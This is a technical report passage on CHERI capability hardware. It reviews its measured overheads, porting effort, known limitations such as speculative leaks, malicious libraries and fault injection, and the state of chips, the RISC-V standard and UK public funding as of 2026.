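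These experiments show that AddressSanitizer misses some bugs, but not how common such bugs are in real software. Machu and colleagues built a tool specifically to search for overflows that AddressSanitizer misses. AdaCore's *Hardware-Driven Security* (2026) says CHERI detected vulnerabilities in "legacy C/C++ codebases", but the experiments used functions with deliberate bugs.

Watson and colleagues report that several companies discovered vulnerabilities while adapting their software to CHERI. The designers had not expected this, since they meant CHERI to stop attacks rather than find bugs. Watson and colleagues suggest that CHERI's speed explains the discoveries. AddressSanitizer typically makes programs two to three times slower, so developers can test much more code with CHERI in the same time. Machu and colleagues did not compare the speed of CHERI and AddressSanitizer.

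### Morello's average slowdown

*Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports how much slower pure-capability programs run than the same programs with ordinary pointers. The team, from Arm and Cambridge, ran seven programs from SPECint 2006, a benchmark suite that includes data compression and video encoding. They used an FPGA copy of Morello, which let them change the design and measure again. The copy ran at about 10 MHz, so the benchmarks took around a week.

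| Design and code | Average slowdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Morello as manufactured | 28.0% | Measured |
| Same design, code that avoids a branch-prediction problem | 15.0% | Measured |
| Faster handling of capability stores added | 7.4% | Measured on a modified design |
| Larger store queues added | 5.7% | Measured on a modified design |
| Future optimised processor | 1.8–3.0% | Projected |

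All these figures are for spatial and referential safety, so the cost of revocation comes on top.

Much of the 28% comes from Morello's short development. Arm had only 12 months to add CHERI to an existing processor, the Neoverse N1, and left parts of the original design unchanged, including the branch predictor, which guesses where a jump will go so the processor can start work there early. Morello can predict the new address but not the new bounds of the program counter capability, so it often has to wait after a function call or return. To avoid these waits, the researchers gave the program counter the same wide bounds throughout. This weakens protection against hijacked jumps, so the change is suitable only for measurement.

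Stores caused further delays. CHERI's revocation system must detect when a program writes a valid capability to a page, and the processor may have to raise an exception when this happens. Morello cannot check whether a store contains a valid capability until the data is ready, and it delays the address translation until then. Newer Arm processors already handle a similar check efficiently because memory tagging requires it. Morello also kept the N1's store queue, which holds data on its way to memory. A pair of capabilities takes up two entries in this queue instead of the one needed for a pair of ordinary pointers.

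The claim that CHERI slows programs by only 2% or 3% comes from the projection of 1.8% to 3.0%. To get it, the researchers compiled programs with 128-bit pointers that held only an ordinary 64-bit address. These programs used extra memory, as CHERI programs do, but performed no capability checks. The method assumes that a mature processor can avoid every slowdown except the one caused by larger pointers. It leaves out part of that slowdown too, because the return addresses and registers that functions save on the stack stayed at 64 bits.

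The choice of programs may also make CHERI look better than it is. The researchers left out a C compiler and a Perl interpreter, which both use pointers heavily, because they had not adapted the old versions in the benchmark suite. The projection is plausible as an average for similar programs on a good design, but 5.7% is the lowest figure the researchers measured with actual capabilities in this study.

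### Differences between workloads

Individual programs can differ widely from the average. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) tested a wider range of software on a real Morello chip with CheriBSD 25.03. The table gives some of its results, calculated from the running times. The last column is for code that avoids the branch-prediction problem.

| Program | Loads that fetch a capability | Extra time | Extra time, branch problem avoided |
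|---|---|---|---|
| lbm, fluid simulation | 0.1% | −7.9% | −7.7% |
| llama.cpp, text generation | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| xz, data compression | 12% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| deepsjeng, chess | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| leela, the game of Go | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| SQLite, database | 50% | 61% | 55% |
| omnetpp, network simulation | 61% | 87% | 74% |
| xalancbmk, XML processing | 81% | 104% | 45% |
| QuickJS, JavaScript interpreter | 57% | 166% | Did not run |

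QuickJS had the worst slowdown, taking 59.87 seconds instead of 22.51, or nearly 2.7 times as long. The abstract gives this slowdown as "1.65×", which counts only the added time.

Programs that load many pointers generally slow down most because they put extra pressure on the caches. While running more than 18,000 small scripts, QuickJS kept creating and discarding objects linked by pointers. With CHERI, it used 55% more memory, and the share of accesses that missed the second-level cache rose from 2.5% to 5.4%.

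Llama.cpp, by contrast, spends most of its time reading long arrays of numbers in order. Sun and colleagues used it to run a model with 7 billion parameters on Morello's main processor, without a GPU, and CHERI made almost no difference to its speed. The lbm benchmark even ran faster with CHERI, perhaps because the compiler arranged its data or instructions differently. The llama.cpp result is encouraging for AI inference, but an AI system also includes databases, parsers and interpreters, whose results were much worse.

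The branch-prediction problem explains more than half of xalancbmk's slowdown but very little of SQLite's. Some of SQLite's remaining 55% slowdown may still be avoidable, because the manufactured chip also had the slow capability stores and small store queues. Nobody has published SQLite results for the improved FPGA designs, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown a better processor would remove.

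Sun and colleagues do not report whether revocation was on. If it was, sweeping could account for part of the extra time, especially in programs that constantly allocate and free memory, such as omnetpp and QuickJS.

### Chip area

CHERI adds circuits for checking bounds, handling compressed capabilities and storing tags. Engineers often express the size of such circuits in gate equivalents, where one unit is the area of a simple logic gate. Orensanz Martinez (2026), in *CHERI Mocha*, gives figures for Ibex, a small 32-bit processor core maintained by the non-profit company lowRISC:

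| Version of Ibex | Gate equivalents | Increase over plain Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57,000 | |
| With physical memory protection | 81,000 | 42% |
| With CHERIoT | 90,000 | 57% |

Physical memory protection is RISC-V's conventional way to control access on chips without a memory management unit. It checks each address against a short list of memory regions. Using CHERIoT instead of physical memory protection adds 9,000 gates, an increase of 11%. Adding CHERIoT to the plain core increases the gate count by 57%.

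Watson and colleagues reported in 2023 that CHERI increased the area of Morello's processor cores and their caches by less than 6%. This comparison slightly favours CHERI, because Morello left out the original N1 design's support for old 32-bit Arm programs, and this offset some of the area that CHERI added.

The percentage is much lower for Morello because it is a large processor with big caches, branch predictors and circuits for running instructions out of order, while Ibex is a simple core whose area is mostly basic logic. Holding the tags in a cache takes only one extra bit for every 128 bits of data, an increase of about 0.8%. CHERIoT's 33,000 extra gates would add less than 1% to a core with 5 million gates. The real increase on a large core is higher because it needs wider registers and has to check several memory accesses at once.

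Neither figure covers a whole chip, which also contains memory and other components that CHERI changes little or not at all. The added area would therefore usually be a smaller share of the whole chip.

### Lines of code changed

In the 2021 desktop study, Watson and colleagues adapted about 6 million lines of C and C++ in three staff-months, changing 0.026% of the lines, or roughly 1,600. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines, more than 50 times the desktop's rate, because a kernel manages memory and creates capabilities for other programs. The F-Stack network library described earlier needed changes to about 1% of its lines.

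Such percentages can make the work look easier than it is. In an early version of the CheriBSD kernel, which used capabilities only for pointers into user programs, developers had to find and adapt code in 146 of 683 source files, according to figures quoted by Farrow. The desktop study also involved some of the world's leading CHERI experts, and newcomers would probably have needed more than three months.

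Code that compiles may still fail when it runs. Sun and colleagues compiled five further programs from the SPEC CPU2017 suite, including the GCC compiler, but CHERI exceptions stopped all of them. CHERI Alliance's *User space support* describes the often quoted 10,000 CheriBSD software packages as already ported, but Watson and colleagues explain in their 2024 overview that the quality varies widely. Some packages pass extensive tests and are in daily use, while others are "known to compile but little more".

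### Fifteen defence teams

*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), is the most detailed independent account of using CHERI. It describes how 15 teams from companies and universities spent up to 12 months moving software to Morello boards. Their projects included a smart camera, drone flight control, a Python interpreter and an operating-system kernel. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI.

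Each team wrote a final report, and Faily analysed these with grounded theory, a method that builds up general themes from passages of text. Six kinds of difficulty emerged:

- **Missing dependencies.** A team working on drone software could not install a Python package because nobody had ported the numerical libraries numpy and scipy to CheriBSD.
- **Scarce knowledge.** Instructions were often out of date or scattered across several sites, and teams could not find adequate guidance on compartments.
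- **Missing tools.** When code crashed inside a compartment, one team's debugger could not show the source line, so the developers resorted to printing messages.
- **Old assumptions in code.** The build tool CMake used the size of a pointer to decide whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, and 128-bit pointers confused it.
- **Performance.** A popular framework for calls between programs at times lost 35% of its throughput.
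- **Instability.** Some boards reset themselves, and faulty drivers crashed the CheriBSD kernel.

The teams also found that code quality generally improved and that the compiler and debugger exposed memory bugs that other tools had missed. One team thought it would be worth testing software on Morello even if the final product ran on an ordinary processor. The code changes were usually small. In a library of 216,650 lines, one team added 10 lines to set up the build and changed 39 others, about 0.02% in total. But Faily cautions that finding the lines to change sometimes took a long time.

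The study is good evidence about the experience of adopting CHERI, but not about its security. The teams mostly checked that their software still worked and only occasionally tested out-of-bounds accesses. Faily coded all the reports alone, although colleagues reviewed the early results. Commercial restrictions prevented direct quotation. Faily describes CHERI as having no temporal safety, which was no longer true of CheriBSD by 2025.

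The CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, a reply to the study, attributes problems to Morello's tight schedule and budget. Arm had to fit CHERI into an existing design and could not verify the hardware as thoroughly as it would a commercial chip. That is a reasonable explanation for the unstable boards and much of the lost speed, but better hardware would not fix the missing libraries or unclear instructions.

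Watson and colleagues report much more favourably on trials by over 40 companies, which they say found CHERI C and C++ easy to learn. Both accounts could be true if the language rules are easy to learn, since most of the defence teams' trouble came from the software and documentation around the language. Faily notes that research commissioned by Discribe, the social-science arm of the UK's CHERI programme, also found that documentation and tools burdened developers.

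## What CHERI does not stop

Even if CHERI worked exactly as Joly and colleagues predicted in Microsoft's review, about a third of the vulnerabilities they examined would remain. They looked only at memory-safety reports, so their estimate leaves out every other kind of bug.

### Bugs that break no pointer rule

CHERI does not stop command injection. Suppose a web server converts pictures by taking the file name a user typed, inserting it into a command, and passing that command to the operating system. If the server doesn't filter the name, the user can add a second command to it, and the system runs both. Every string stays inside its buffer and every pointer is valid, so CHERI's checks all pass. CHERI also doesn't detect a shop's failure to check whether a customer owns the invoice they asked for, a private file that an administrator has made public by mistake, or the prompt injections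 described earlier.

Compartments can limit the damage. If the conversion code ran without any capability for starting other programs, the injected command would fail. But a compartment can still misuse any power it needs for its job.

Type confusion is a memory error that can also stay within bounds. Suppose a visitor's record stores the number of visits in the same position where an administrator's record stores an access level. If a program mistakes the visitor's record for an administrator's, it reads nine visits as access level 9. The validity tag stops a program from using an integer as a pointer, but not from confusing two integers or two valid pointers. *Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024) reports that type confusion made up 14% of Microsoft's memory-safety defects in 2019. In a 2021 talk about their review, Joly and colleagues listed it among the bugs that attackers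 could still exploit on CHERI, though they expected exploitation to be significantly harder.

### Attacks that end in a crash

When a program tries to read past the end of a buffer, the processor can block the read but has no correct value to return, so the operating system normally ends the program. An attacker who can no longer steal a server's keys may still be able to shut the server down, and can repeat the attack after each restart.

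Keeping the program running is difficult. *CompartOS* (2022) describes an operating system that uses CHERI compartments in embedded devices, and demonstrates it on a vehicle control unit. In one test, the compartment under attack dropped the malicious command and returned an error to its caller, but nothing freed the buffers it had already allocated. An attacker could therefore use up the memory by sending the command repeatedly.

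Another compartment, which handled a vehicle communication protocol, was small and simple enough to restart from a saved copy of its original contents and still meet the system's deadlines. For a third compartment, which nothing critical relied on, handling the error took only 22 microseconds. This kind of recovery suits components that can safely lose their current work. A database in the middle of a transaction, or a kernel like the one that crashed in the FreeBSD test described earlier, is much harder to restart.

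### Software that CHERI has to trust

The hardware enforces whatever bounds and permissions software sets. A mistake in a few trusted programs can therefore remove the protection without breaking any of CHERI's rules:

| Trusted software | Possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Gives a pointer to one local variable the bounds of the whole stack | An overflow can reach other functions' variables |
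| Allocator | Reuses a freed block before the sweep | An old pointer reaches the new owner's data |
| Kernel | Maps two programs' private addresses to the same physical memory | Each program can read the other's data through valid capabilities |
| Compartment switcher | Leaves a capability in a register | The next compartment can use it |

Designs that add protection can also require users to trust more software. FRESCO, which disables pointers to finished functions, relies on the compiler to insert the right instructions at the start and end of each protected function. Gülmez and colleagues used a proof checker to verify the core of the analysis that chooses those functions, but users still have to trust the rest of the compiler and the allocator.

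In January 2026, Guzairov and colleagues examined CheriBSD and Morello Linux, a version of Linux for Arm's Morello board, and showed what can go wrong in practice. They assumed an attacker who controls the code of one library inside a program, perhaps after tampering with it before the program's developers received it. The attacker tries to read or change the main program's data. The library may call common system libraries, but the study excluded attacks that make system calls directly or already have kernel privileges.

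The researchers assumed that the hardware was sound and searched for capabilities that other software had left within the library's reach. They found four weaknesses:

| Weakness | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with library compartments and revocation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries share a stack that still holds capabilities from earlier calls | Exploitable | Blocked | A separate stack for each compartment |
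| The run-time linker gives libraries a pointer to its internal records, which contain powerful capabilities | Exploitable | Exploitable | Seal the pointer |
| The allocator hands out memory that still contains another component's capabilities | Exploitable | Exploitable | Clear memory when a program frees it |
| A library keeps pointers to memory it has freed | Exploitable | Blocked | Revocation |

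On CheriBSD, a malicious library used the linker weakness to steal a private encryption key from the main program, even though library compartments were on. The demonstration somewhat favoured the attacker, because the researchers knew roughly where to look and the key began with a recognisable line of text. On Morello Linux, an example program had sealed its secret correctly but left the capability for unsealing it on the shared stack, where the library found it.

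Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers rather than the CHERI architecture. Their evidence supports this, since the library never forged or widened a capability. CheriBSD's existing protections also stopped two of the four attacks, and the other two have plausible software fixes.

Putting compartments in one address space makes leaked pointers more dangerous. A pointer that leaks from one ordinary process to another is just a number there, but a capability that leaks between compartments works immediately and may lead to many more. In the CheriBSD demonstration, the researchers reached 75 capabilities through the records of the thread-management library alone.

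CheriBSD's designers did not intend library compartments to confine malicious libraries, and a plugin from an unknown author may be malicious. Anyone who wants to use them to confine such a plugin should first check that both gaps are closed in their version of CheriBSD.

### Memory that nobody has cleared

A program that reserves memory may receive data left there by the previous owner. CHERI allows the program to read this data because it lies within the new owner's bounds. The data might include an encryption key or an address that helps an attacker work out where the program keeps its data.

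On CHERI, the old contents of reused memory can include working capabilities, as the allocator weakness shows. The stack has the same problem because reserving stack space does not clear validity tags. FRESCO's compiler therefore looks for places where a function might read an old capability and clears the tags there.

Microsoft's estimate depends on software dealing with this problem. Gülmez and colleagues break the estimate down as follows:

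- CHERI's default protection would have stopped 31% of the vulnerabilities.
- Cornucopia's revocation would have stopped another 24%.
- Protection against uninitialised memory would have stopped at least 12% more.

Together these make up Microsoft's 67%.

Compilers and allocators usually remedy this by filling memory with zeros, which takes time. Gülmez and colleagues instead propose conditional capabilities, which carry an extra boundary between memory the program has written and memory it has not. At first, the program can write to the 64-byte buffer at address 8192 but not read it. Once the program has written the first 16 bytes, the boundary moves to 8208. The program can then read those bytes, but reading the byte at 8220 still causes an exception. After the program has filled the buffer, the pointer behaves like an ordinary capability.

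The boundary is part of the pointer, so the compiler has to update it as the program passes the pointer around. Otherwise the processor might reject a legitimate read. In more than 1,000 small test programs, the prototype caught every dangerous read and raised six false alarms, all for harmless reads of uninitialised memory. On a small processor running on an FPGA, the feature added about 3.5% to running time. CHERI itself added roughly the same amount, for a total of 7%.

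Those results come from small programs and a benchmark for embedded processors. Larger systems may be harder, as PoisonCap's trouble with partly filled buffers suggests.

### Speculative execution

When a processor predicts wrongly during speculative execution, it discards the results, but it may already have loaded data into the cache. An attacker can sometimes infer that data by timing later memory accesses.

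CHERI's instruction-set specification defines only the final results visible to a program. A processor can therefore follow it exactly and still use an invalid capability while speculatively executing instructions that it later discards. CHERI's designers Watson, Woodruff and colleagues (2018) warned in *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI)* that speculative execution could leak data between compartments.

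In *Safe Speculation for CHERI* (2024), Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated such a leak on CHERI-Toooba, the research processor used in the revocation experiments. The processor passed each new capability to the next instruction one cycle before finishing the checks, so the attacker's code could briefly use a forged capability. In a test on CheriBSD, one part of a program read another part's secret at about 1.4 bytes per second, without errors. The processor ran on an FPGA, and the researchers expect the attack to be much faster on a commercial chip.

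To prevent such leaks, Fuchs and colleagues proposed the Capability Speculation Contract, a rule for processor designers. Even when working ahead, a processor may access memory only through capabilities that the program really holds or could load through those it holds. They changed CHERI-Toooba in two ways to follow the rule:

- An illegal operation on a capability now clears the result's tag instead of raising an exception later. The next instruction therefore receives a capability that is already invalid. This did not slow the processor, and the RISC-V draft adopted the same behaviour.
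- After a jump, the processor assumes that the bounds of the program counter capability have not changed. If they have, it discards the work it did on that assumption. This made SPEC programs 3.43% slower on average, but the circuits became smaller.

Morello's way of handling these bounds had an overhead of 10.7% in the same comparison and enforces the rule only partly. The results suggest that designers can prevent forged capabilities from leaking data with modest overhead. However, Fuchs and colleagues looked for violations by running random sequences of instructions, and acknowledge that this could have missed some.

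Compartments can also influence one another through the records a processor uses to make predictions. *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI* (Fuchs, 2025) describes a design that gives each compartment an identifier so that the processor can keep these records separate. This was considerably faster than stopping the processor from working ahead whenever it switches compartments. The design is still a prototype, and its effect on power use and chip area is uncertain.

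The contract does not protect secrets that a program is allowed to read. Encryption libraries often use constant-time code, which does not choose instructions or memory addresses based on a secret, so its timing reveals nothing about the secret. But if the processor mispredicts where a function will return, it may briefly run other code that uses a secret as part of an address. That access uses only genuine capabilities, so it satisfies the contract, but it still leaves a trace in the cache.

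BLACKOUT, an earlier CHERI extension, was designed to mark secrets and block any instruction that would reveal them. *SCHERI* demonstrates two working attacks on its prototype. BLACKOUT protects a secret on the stack when the program reaches it through a specially marked capability, but the ordinary stack pointer covers the same memory. In SCHERI's design, the processor instead treats data loaded through the stack pointer as secret unless it is marked public. The paper proves that, in a mathematical model of this design, constant-time programs stay constant-time under speculation. The model excludes physical measurements, such as a chip's power use.

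### Physical faults

CHERI's checks also depend on the hardware working correctly. An attacker with access to a device can disturb its power supply or aim a laser at the chip, which may change a stored bit or make the processor skip a step. CHERI's specification excludes physical attacks, but they are a realistic threat to cars, industrial equipment and other devices within an attacker's reach. Some faults don't require physical access. In the Rowhammer attack, software changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby locations.

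Schreyer studied the problem in a 2026 master's thesis at Ericsson and KTH, a Swedish technical university. Schreyer modified an emulator, a program that imitates a CHERI processor, so that it could flip a bit in a capability's tag or bounds, or skip the check before a store. Schreyer then ran programs with known memory errors on it.

One precisely placed fault was enough to make a buffer overflow succeed, change a variable that controlled the program's decisions, or keep an old pointer working after revocation. Redirecting the program to other code took one or two faults in the main tests. On an ordinary processor without other defences, an attacker could exploit the same bugs without any faults.

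These numbers are lower limits. The emulator placed every fault perfectly, while a real attacker might need many attempts. Schreyer also assumed that the attacker knew the program's code and memory layout. The tests left out defences that a real chip might have, such as memory that corrects single-bit errors.

CHERI still made some attacks harder after a fault. To redirect a program, the attacker needed either a valid capability for the new code or a second fault to restore a missing tag. An attack that changes many pointers failed. Even a version adapted to a 32-bit processor would have needed at least eight faults just to restore tags.

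Schreyer recommends several layers of protection:

- Error-correcting memory or duplicate records can protect tags and the revocation bitmap.
- A cryptographic code can reveal changes to a capability's other fields.
- A separate check before an important store means that skipping one check is no longer enough.
- Voltage and clock monitors can detect some attempts to disturb the chip.

Some of these need new hardware, and the extra checks would slow programs down. Schreyer also suggests using compartments to limit what an attacker can reach after a successful fault, but did not test this idea.

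## Chips, standards and adoption programmes

In late 2026, developers could test software on CHERI boards and chipmakers could license CHERI processor designs, but no mainstream phone, PC or server contained a CHERI processor. The first CHERI microcontroller meant for commercial sale had come back from the factory only that year.

### What companies could buy, license or test

A chipmaker can license a finished processor design, called a core, for its chip instead of designing its own processor. Developers can load the core onto an FPGA and adapt their software before the chip exists.

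| Product | Type of core | Maker | Latest known status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morello | 64-bit Arm | Arm | Research prototype, made in limited numbers | Shipped from 2022 |
| X730 | 64-bit RISC-V | Codasip | Core available to license, with an FPGA kit for developers | Demonstrated in 2023 |
| ICENI | 32-bit RISC-V, CHERIoT Ibex | SCI Semiconductor | First chips made, volume shipments not announced | First batch by March 2026 |
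| Sonata | 32-bit RISC-V, CHERIoT Ibex on an FPGA | lowRISC | Evaluation board, available | By April 2025 |
| CHERI Mocha | 64-bit RISC-V, CVA6-CHERI | lowRISC | Open prototype design, no chip | Begun October 2025, work planned until 2028 |
| Successor to OpenTitan Earl Grey | CHERI core planned | OpenTitan project | In development | No release date |

In *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, Anderson, Clarke and colleagues call Morello the most capable CHERI system but stress that it is a prototype, not a commercial product. A company can use it to test whether its software works with capabilities, but cannot plan a product around it.

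Codasip, a European processor designer, sells cores for other companies' products. Its chief executive, Ron Black, said in CHERI Alliance's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI* that the company had sold its low-end line, which lacked CHERI, and would concentrate on faster CHERI processors. It also plans to sell chips and FPGAs, because customers in defence and critical infrastructure asked for physical products. The commitment is strong, but customers whose equipment has to last for decades face a risk, because Codasip's board had considered selling the company only nine months earlier.

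Unlike Codasip, lowRISC works on both small and large CHERI designs. Its Sonata board emulates a small CHERIoT microcontroller. CHERI Mocha is a larger design that can run a full operating system. It is intended as a secure enclave, a separate part of a chip that handles sensitive work such as storing keys. According to Orensanz Martinez, developers can try Mocha in a simulator or on an FPGA board, and lowRISC hopes to make it a reference design for the RISC-V standard.

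OpenTitan's first chip design, Earl Grey, does not include CHERI. It has reached production with Google, according to a press release in The Manila Times (2025). The UK government is paying lowRISC to prepare CVA6-CHERI for future security platforms such as OpenTitan. OpenTitan's developers are also working on the smaller CHERIoT form, as the memory-sweeping circuit described earlier shows.

### SCI's forecasts and its first chips

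SCI has made slower progress than it expected. In the LLVM discussion that Anderson and colleagues started, an SCI developer wrote that the first chips were at the factory and that the company would be "shipping in volume in early 2026". When the CHERIoT project announced version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025, SCI was still waiting for those chips and planned to scale up to mass production in the new year.

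The first batch of ICENI chips had arrived by March 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), by an SCI co-founder, describes a complete CHERIoT system that runs at up to 250 MHz and has extra circuits to speed up protection for freed memory. Developers who had been using Sonata or a simulator could now move to a manufactured chip.

In September, Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5m to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026) reported that SCI had made its first devices and had orders worth over £2 million. SCI's chief executive, Haydn Povey, said the new investment would let the company "step up production". In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips.

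SCI had therefore not announced volume shipments by that point, and its need for money to increase production suggests that quantities were small. EPS Global (2025) had agreed to distribute the chips worldwide, but the agreement does not show that any were in stock. SCI had also won £7.7 million in government contracts, nearly four times the value of its orders, so public money was still supporting much of its work.

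The funding announcement also exaggerates how new ICENI is. *Start-up behind world's first 'memory-safe' chip raises £5m*, published by Mercia, one of SCI's investors, presents the range as the first chips based on CHERI, but Arm had shipped Morello four years earlier. The CHERIoT project more accurately describes ICENI as the first manufactured chip to use the CHERIoT design.

### The RISC-V standard

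Chipmakers, compiler writers and operating-system developers need to agree on what each CHERI instruction does. Without a standard, software written for one company's chip may not run on another's. The RISC-V chips and simulators that Anderson and colleagues list use older, non-standard versions of the CHERI instructions.

RISC-V International, which manages the instruction set, planned to finish the standard in 2025. Its *CHERI Ratification Plan* set a freeze for 15 June, a technical steering committee vote for 27 August and final board approval for 28 August. The organisation missed all three dates. In March 2026, FreeBSD developer Brooks Davis still expected the standard "shortly". In May the draft was "Stable", meaning that RISC-V International expected only limited changes but could still make larger ones.

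Stabilisation is the third of six stages. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* sets out what follows:

1. Members review the stable draft for at least two weeks.
2. The draft is frozen, after which only critical problems justify a change, and an architecture committee decides whether it is ready.
3. Anyone can comment during a 30-day public review.
4. The technical steering committee votes, and then the board. With the board's approval, the draft becomes version 1.0.

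Compiler developers were using draft 0.9.8.2 on 29 May 2026, nine months after the planned approval date. This is the latest dated evidence of progress, and it is unclear whether RISC-V International has since frozen or ratified the draft. The original plan allowed about ten weeks between the freeze and final approval, so a summer freeze could have led to ratification before the end of the year.

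RISC-V International lists the base instructions, virtual memory and hardware support for revocation as stable. Support for hypervisors is experimental because nobody has fully prototyped it, so the first version of the standard will not include it. Cloud companies rely on hypervisors and would probably wait for that support.

The standard also allows more than one capability format, because a 32-bit capability has too few spare bits for one format to suit both a controller with a few megabytes of memory and a core in a much larger chip. Software that doesn't examine the raw bits of a capability can normally move between formats, although it may need to be recompiled.

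RISC-V did not have enough unused instruction codes to add a capability version of every load and store, so the designers added a mode setting to the program counter. This setting determines whether an instruction treats its pointer as an integer or a capability. A chip with this feature can run existing RISC-V programs unchanged, while recompiled programs get CHERI's full protection. The feature is optional in the current draft, so makers of small chips can leave it out to save space.

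### How CHERIoT relates to the standard

CHERIoT 1.0 is a finished specification outside the RISC-V standard. Its developers last changed the instructions in December 2024, and two cores implement them. Ibex executes at most one instruction at a time, while the faster Kudu can execute two. SCI could therefore manufacture ICENI without waiting for RISC-V International.

The drawback is that the industry will have to support two versions of CHERIoT. Version 2.0 is meant to use the common RISC-V base and add CHERIoT's special features as extensions, two of which are already in the draft. The developers aim to keep source code reusable, but they have not promised that programs compiled for version 1.0 will run on version 2.0 chips. Many of the devices SCI is aiming at will be in use for ten years or more, so compilers will need to support version 1.0 long after version 2.0 appears.

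This seems a reasonable compromise for microcontrollers, because the manufacturer usually compiles all of a device's software itself and can recompile it for the next model. Phone and PC users expect to install programs that someone else compiled, so those markets depend much more on a settled standard.

### Compilers and operating systems

Most CHERI software relies on LLVM, a collection of compiler tools that Apple, Google and many others use. For years, CHERI's developers kept their changes in separate copies of LLVM. Anderson and colleagues describe two, a research copy based on LLVM 17 and a CHERIoT copy that had reached LLVM 20. Maintaining separate copies duplicates work and can leave programmers with outdated compilers.

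Anderson and colleagues proposed adding about 40,000 lines to the main version of LLVM, but leaving out Morello support because so few boards exist. Other LLVM developers largely welcomed the plan, partly because it would help fix general problems in how LLVM handles pointers. One worried about having to maintain CHERIoT's non-standard instructions long after the RISC-V standard was finished.

LLVM's support for the new standard was at an early stage in May 2026. *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (Richardson and Clarke, 2026) added most of the base instructions to LLVM's assembler, which turns written machine instructions into binary code. Loads, stores and jumps were to follow. The main version of LLVM could not yet compile C programs for the standard, so programmers still needed one of the separate copies. The ratification plan does not include support in GCC, the other widely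 used open-source compiler.

FreeBSD has the most detailed timetable of the large operating systems. Capabilities Limited, where Davis works, is moving the more mature parts of CheriBSD into the main system. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, gives this schedule:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| September 2025 – March 2026 | A kernel in which every pointer is a capability |
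| April – September 2026 | Programs in which every pointer is a capability |
| October 2026 – February 2027 | Library compartments |
| March – June 2027 | Revocation of pointers to freed heap memory |

The aim is to include all of this in FreeBSD 16. At the end of January 2026, with two months left in the first period, the kernel compiled but was untested and lacked some functions. Revocation, which protects freed memory, comes last, so any delay would most likely affect it. The plan excludes co-processes because Davis and his colleagues do not consider them ready.

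Some of CheriBSD's changes to FreeBSD affect how the kernel copies data to and from programs. Each copy must either keep or drop the data's validity tags. In more than 90% of the places where CheriBSD's code makes such a copy, the data contains no pointers. Its developers therefore made the ordinary copying functions drop tags and added separate functions that keep them, so that a programmer cannot pass on a capability by accident.

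According to the ratification plan, Linux runs on CHERI with fewer applications than CheriBSD. Developers have also adapted several systems for embedded devices to CHERI, including seL4, FreeRTOS and RTEMS. The adapted versions are often separate copies, so the standard releases may not support CHERI. Developers would also have to extend seL4's machine-checked proofs to cover the new code.

### Public funding

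CHERI has depended on public money from the start, and DARPA continued to support it after the early research. Davis lists seven contracts from DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with numbers that date them from 2010 to 2024.

The largest programme was the UK's Digital Security by Design, which began in 2019 and funded Morello. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) puts the government's original contribution at £70 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *CHERI Security Hardware Program Essential to UK Security, Says Government* gives £80 million, perhaps because it includes some money that other departments added later.

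The evaluation compares the results with the programme's targets:

| Measure | Target | Result by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| Private co-investment | £117 million | £238 million |
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Postgraduate degrees | 30 | 54 |
| Companies that judged Morello suitable for future products | 200 | Not reached |
| Private research investment by 2027 | £800 million | Dependent on more large investors |

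The programme did well on research and training and less well on industrial use. Nearly £132 million of the co-investment figure was related spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft outside the funded projects. That spending shows interest in the technology, but the money was not available to the programme.

UKRI, the UK's public research funder, judged the programme a success "against its initial objectives for activities and outputs". That is a narrow standard, and much of the evidence came from people who ran the programme or led its projects. The evaluators acknowledged that they found no effect on cyber attacks or productivity, because no product based on the technology was on the market.

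The evaluators also concluded that the original plan had failed for the time being. The government had expected Arm to include CHERI in a standard processor design, from which it would spread to the main mobile operating systems. The evaluators thought this unlikely in the medium term and saw microcontrollers as a better route. The programme had already adjusted by paying for Sonata and a second RISC-V test board, Symphony.

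Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, later awarded up to £21 million. According to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, almost £15 million went to three hardware projects:

- EnSilica is making a networking microcontroller for vehicles and factories.
- SCI is designing a faster chip with the Kudu core, an AI accelerator from Google and encryption meant to resist quantum computers.
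- lowRISC is preparing CVA6-CHERI for commercial use.

Another £6.1 million went to five software projects, including the FreeBSD work, CHERI support for the embedded operating system Zephyr, and tools from SCI for checking C code and compiling Rust.

These contracts increase the supply of CHERI products, but the products also need buyers. In April 2025 the government advertised a project to deploy CHERI in sectors of national importance, aiming to test the technology in real operating conditions and build a commercially viable supply chain (Find a Tender, 2025). PA Consulting runs the project, and *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes plans to combine demand from several sectors. This could help a small chipmaker more than another research grant, because each chip costs much less to make when customers order in bulk.

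Official publicity has sometimes overstated what the funding will achieve. In UKRI's announcement, the cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, said that CHERI could stop up to 70% of the most common cyber attacks. Her claim, like Farrow's version of the Microsoft figure, applies an estimate about memory-safety bugs too broadly.

### The CHERI Alliance and its assessment

The CHERI Alliance is an industry body that promotes CHERI and helps develop common standards and software for it. Codasip and SCI, which both sell CHERI products, are founding members. Universities and research groups also belong. In a presentation dated 7 October 2026, the CHERI Alliance (2026) described itself as the UK government's partner for CHERI adoption.

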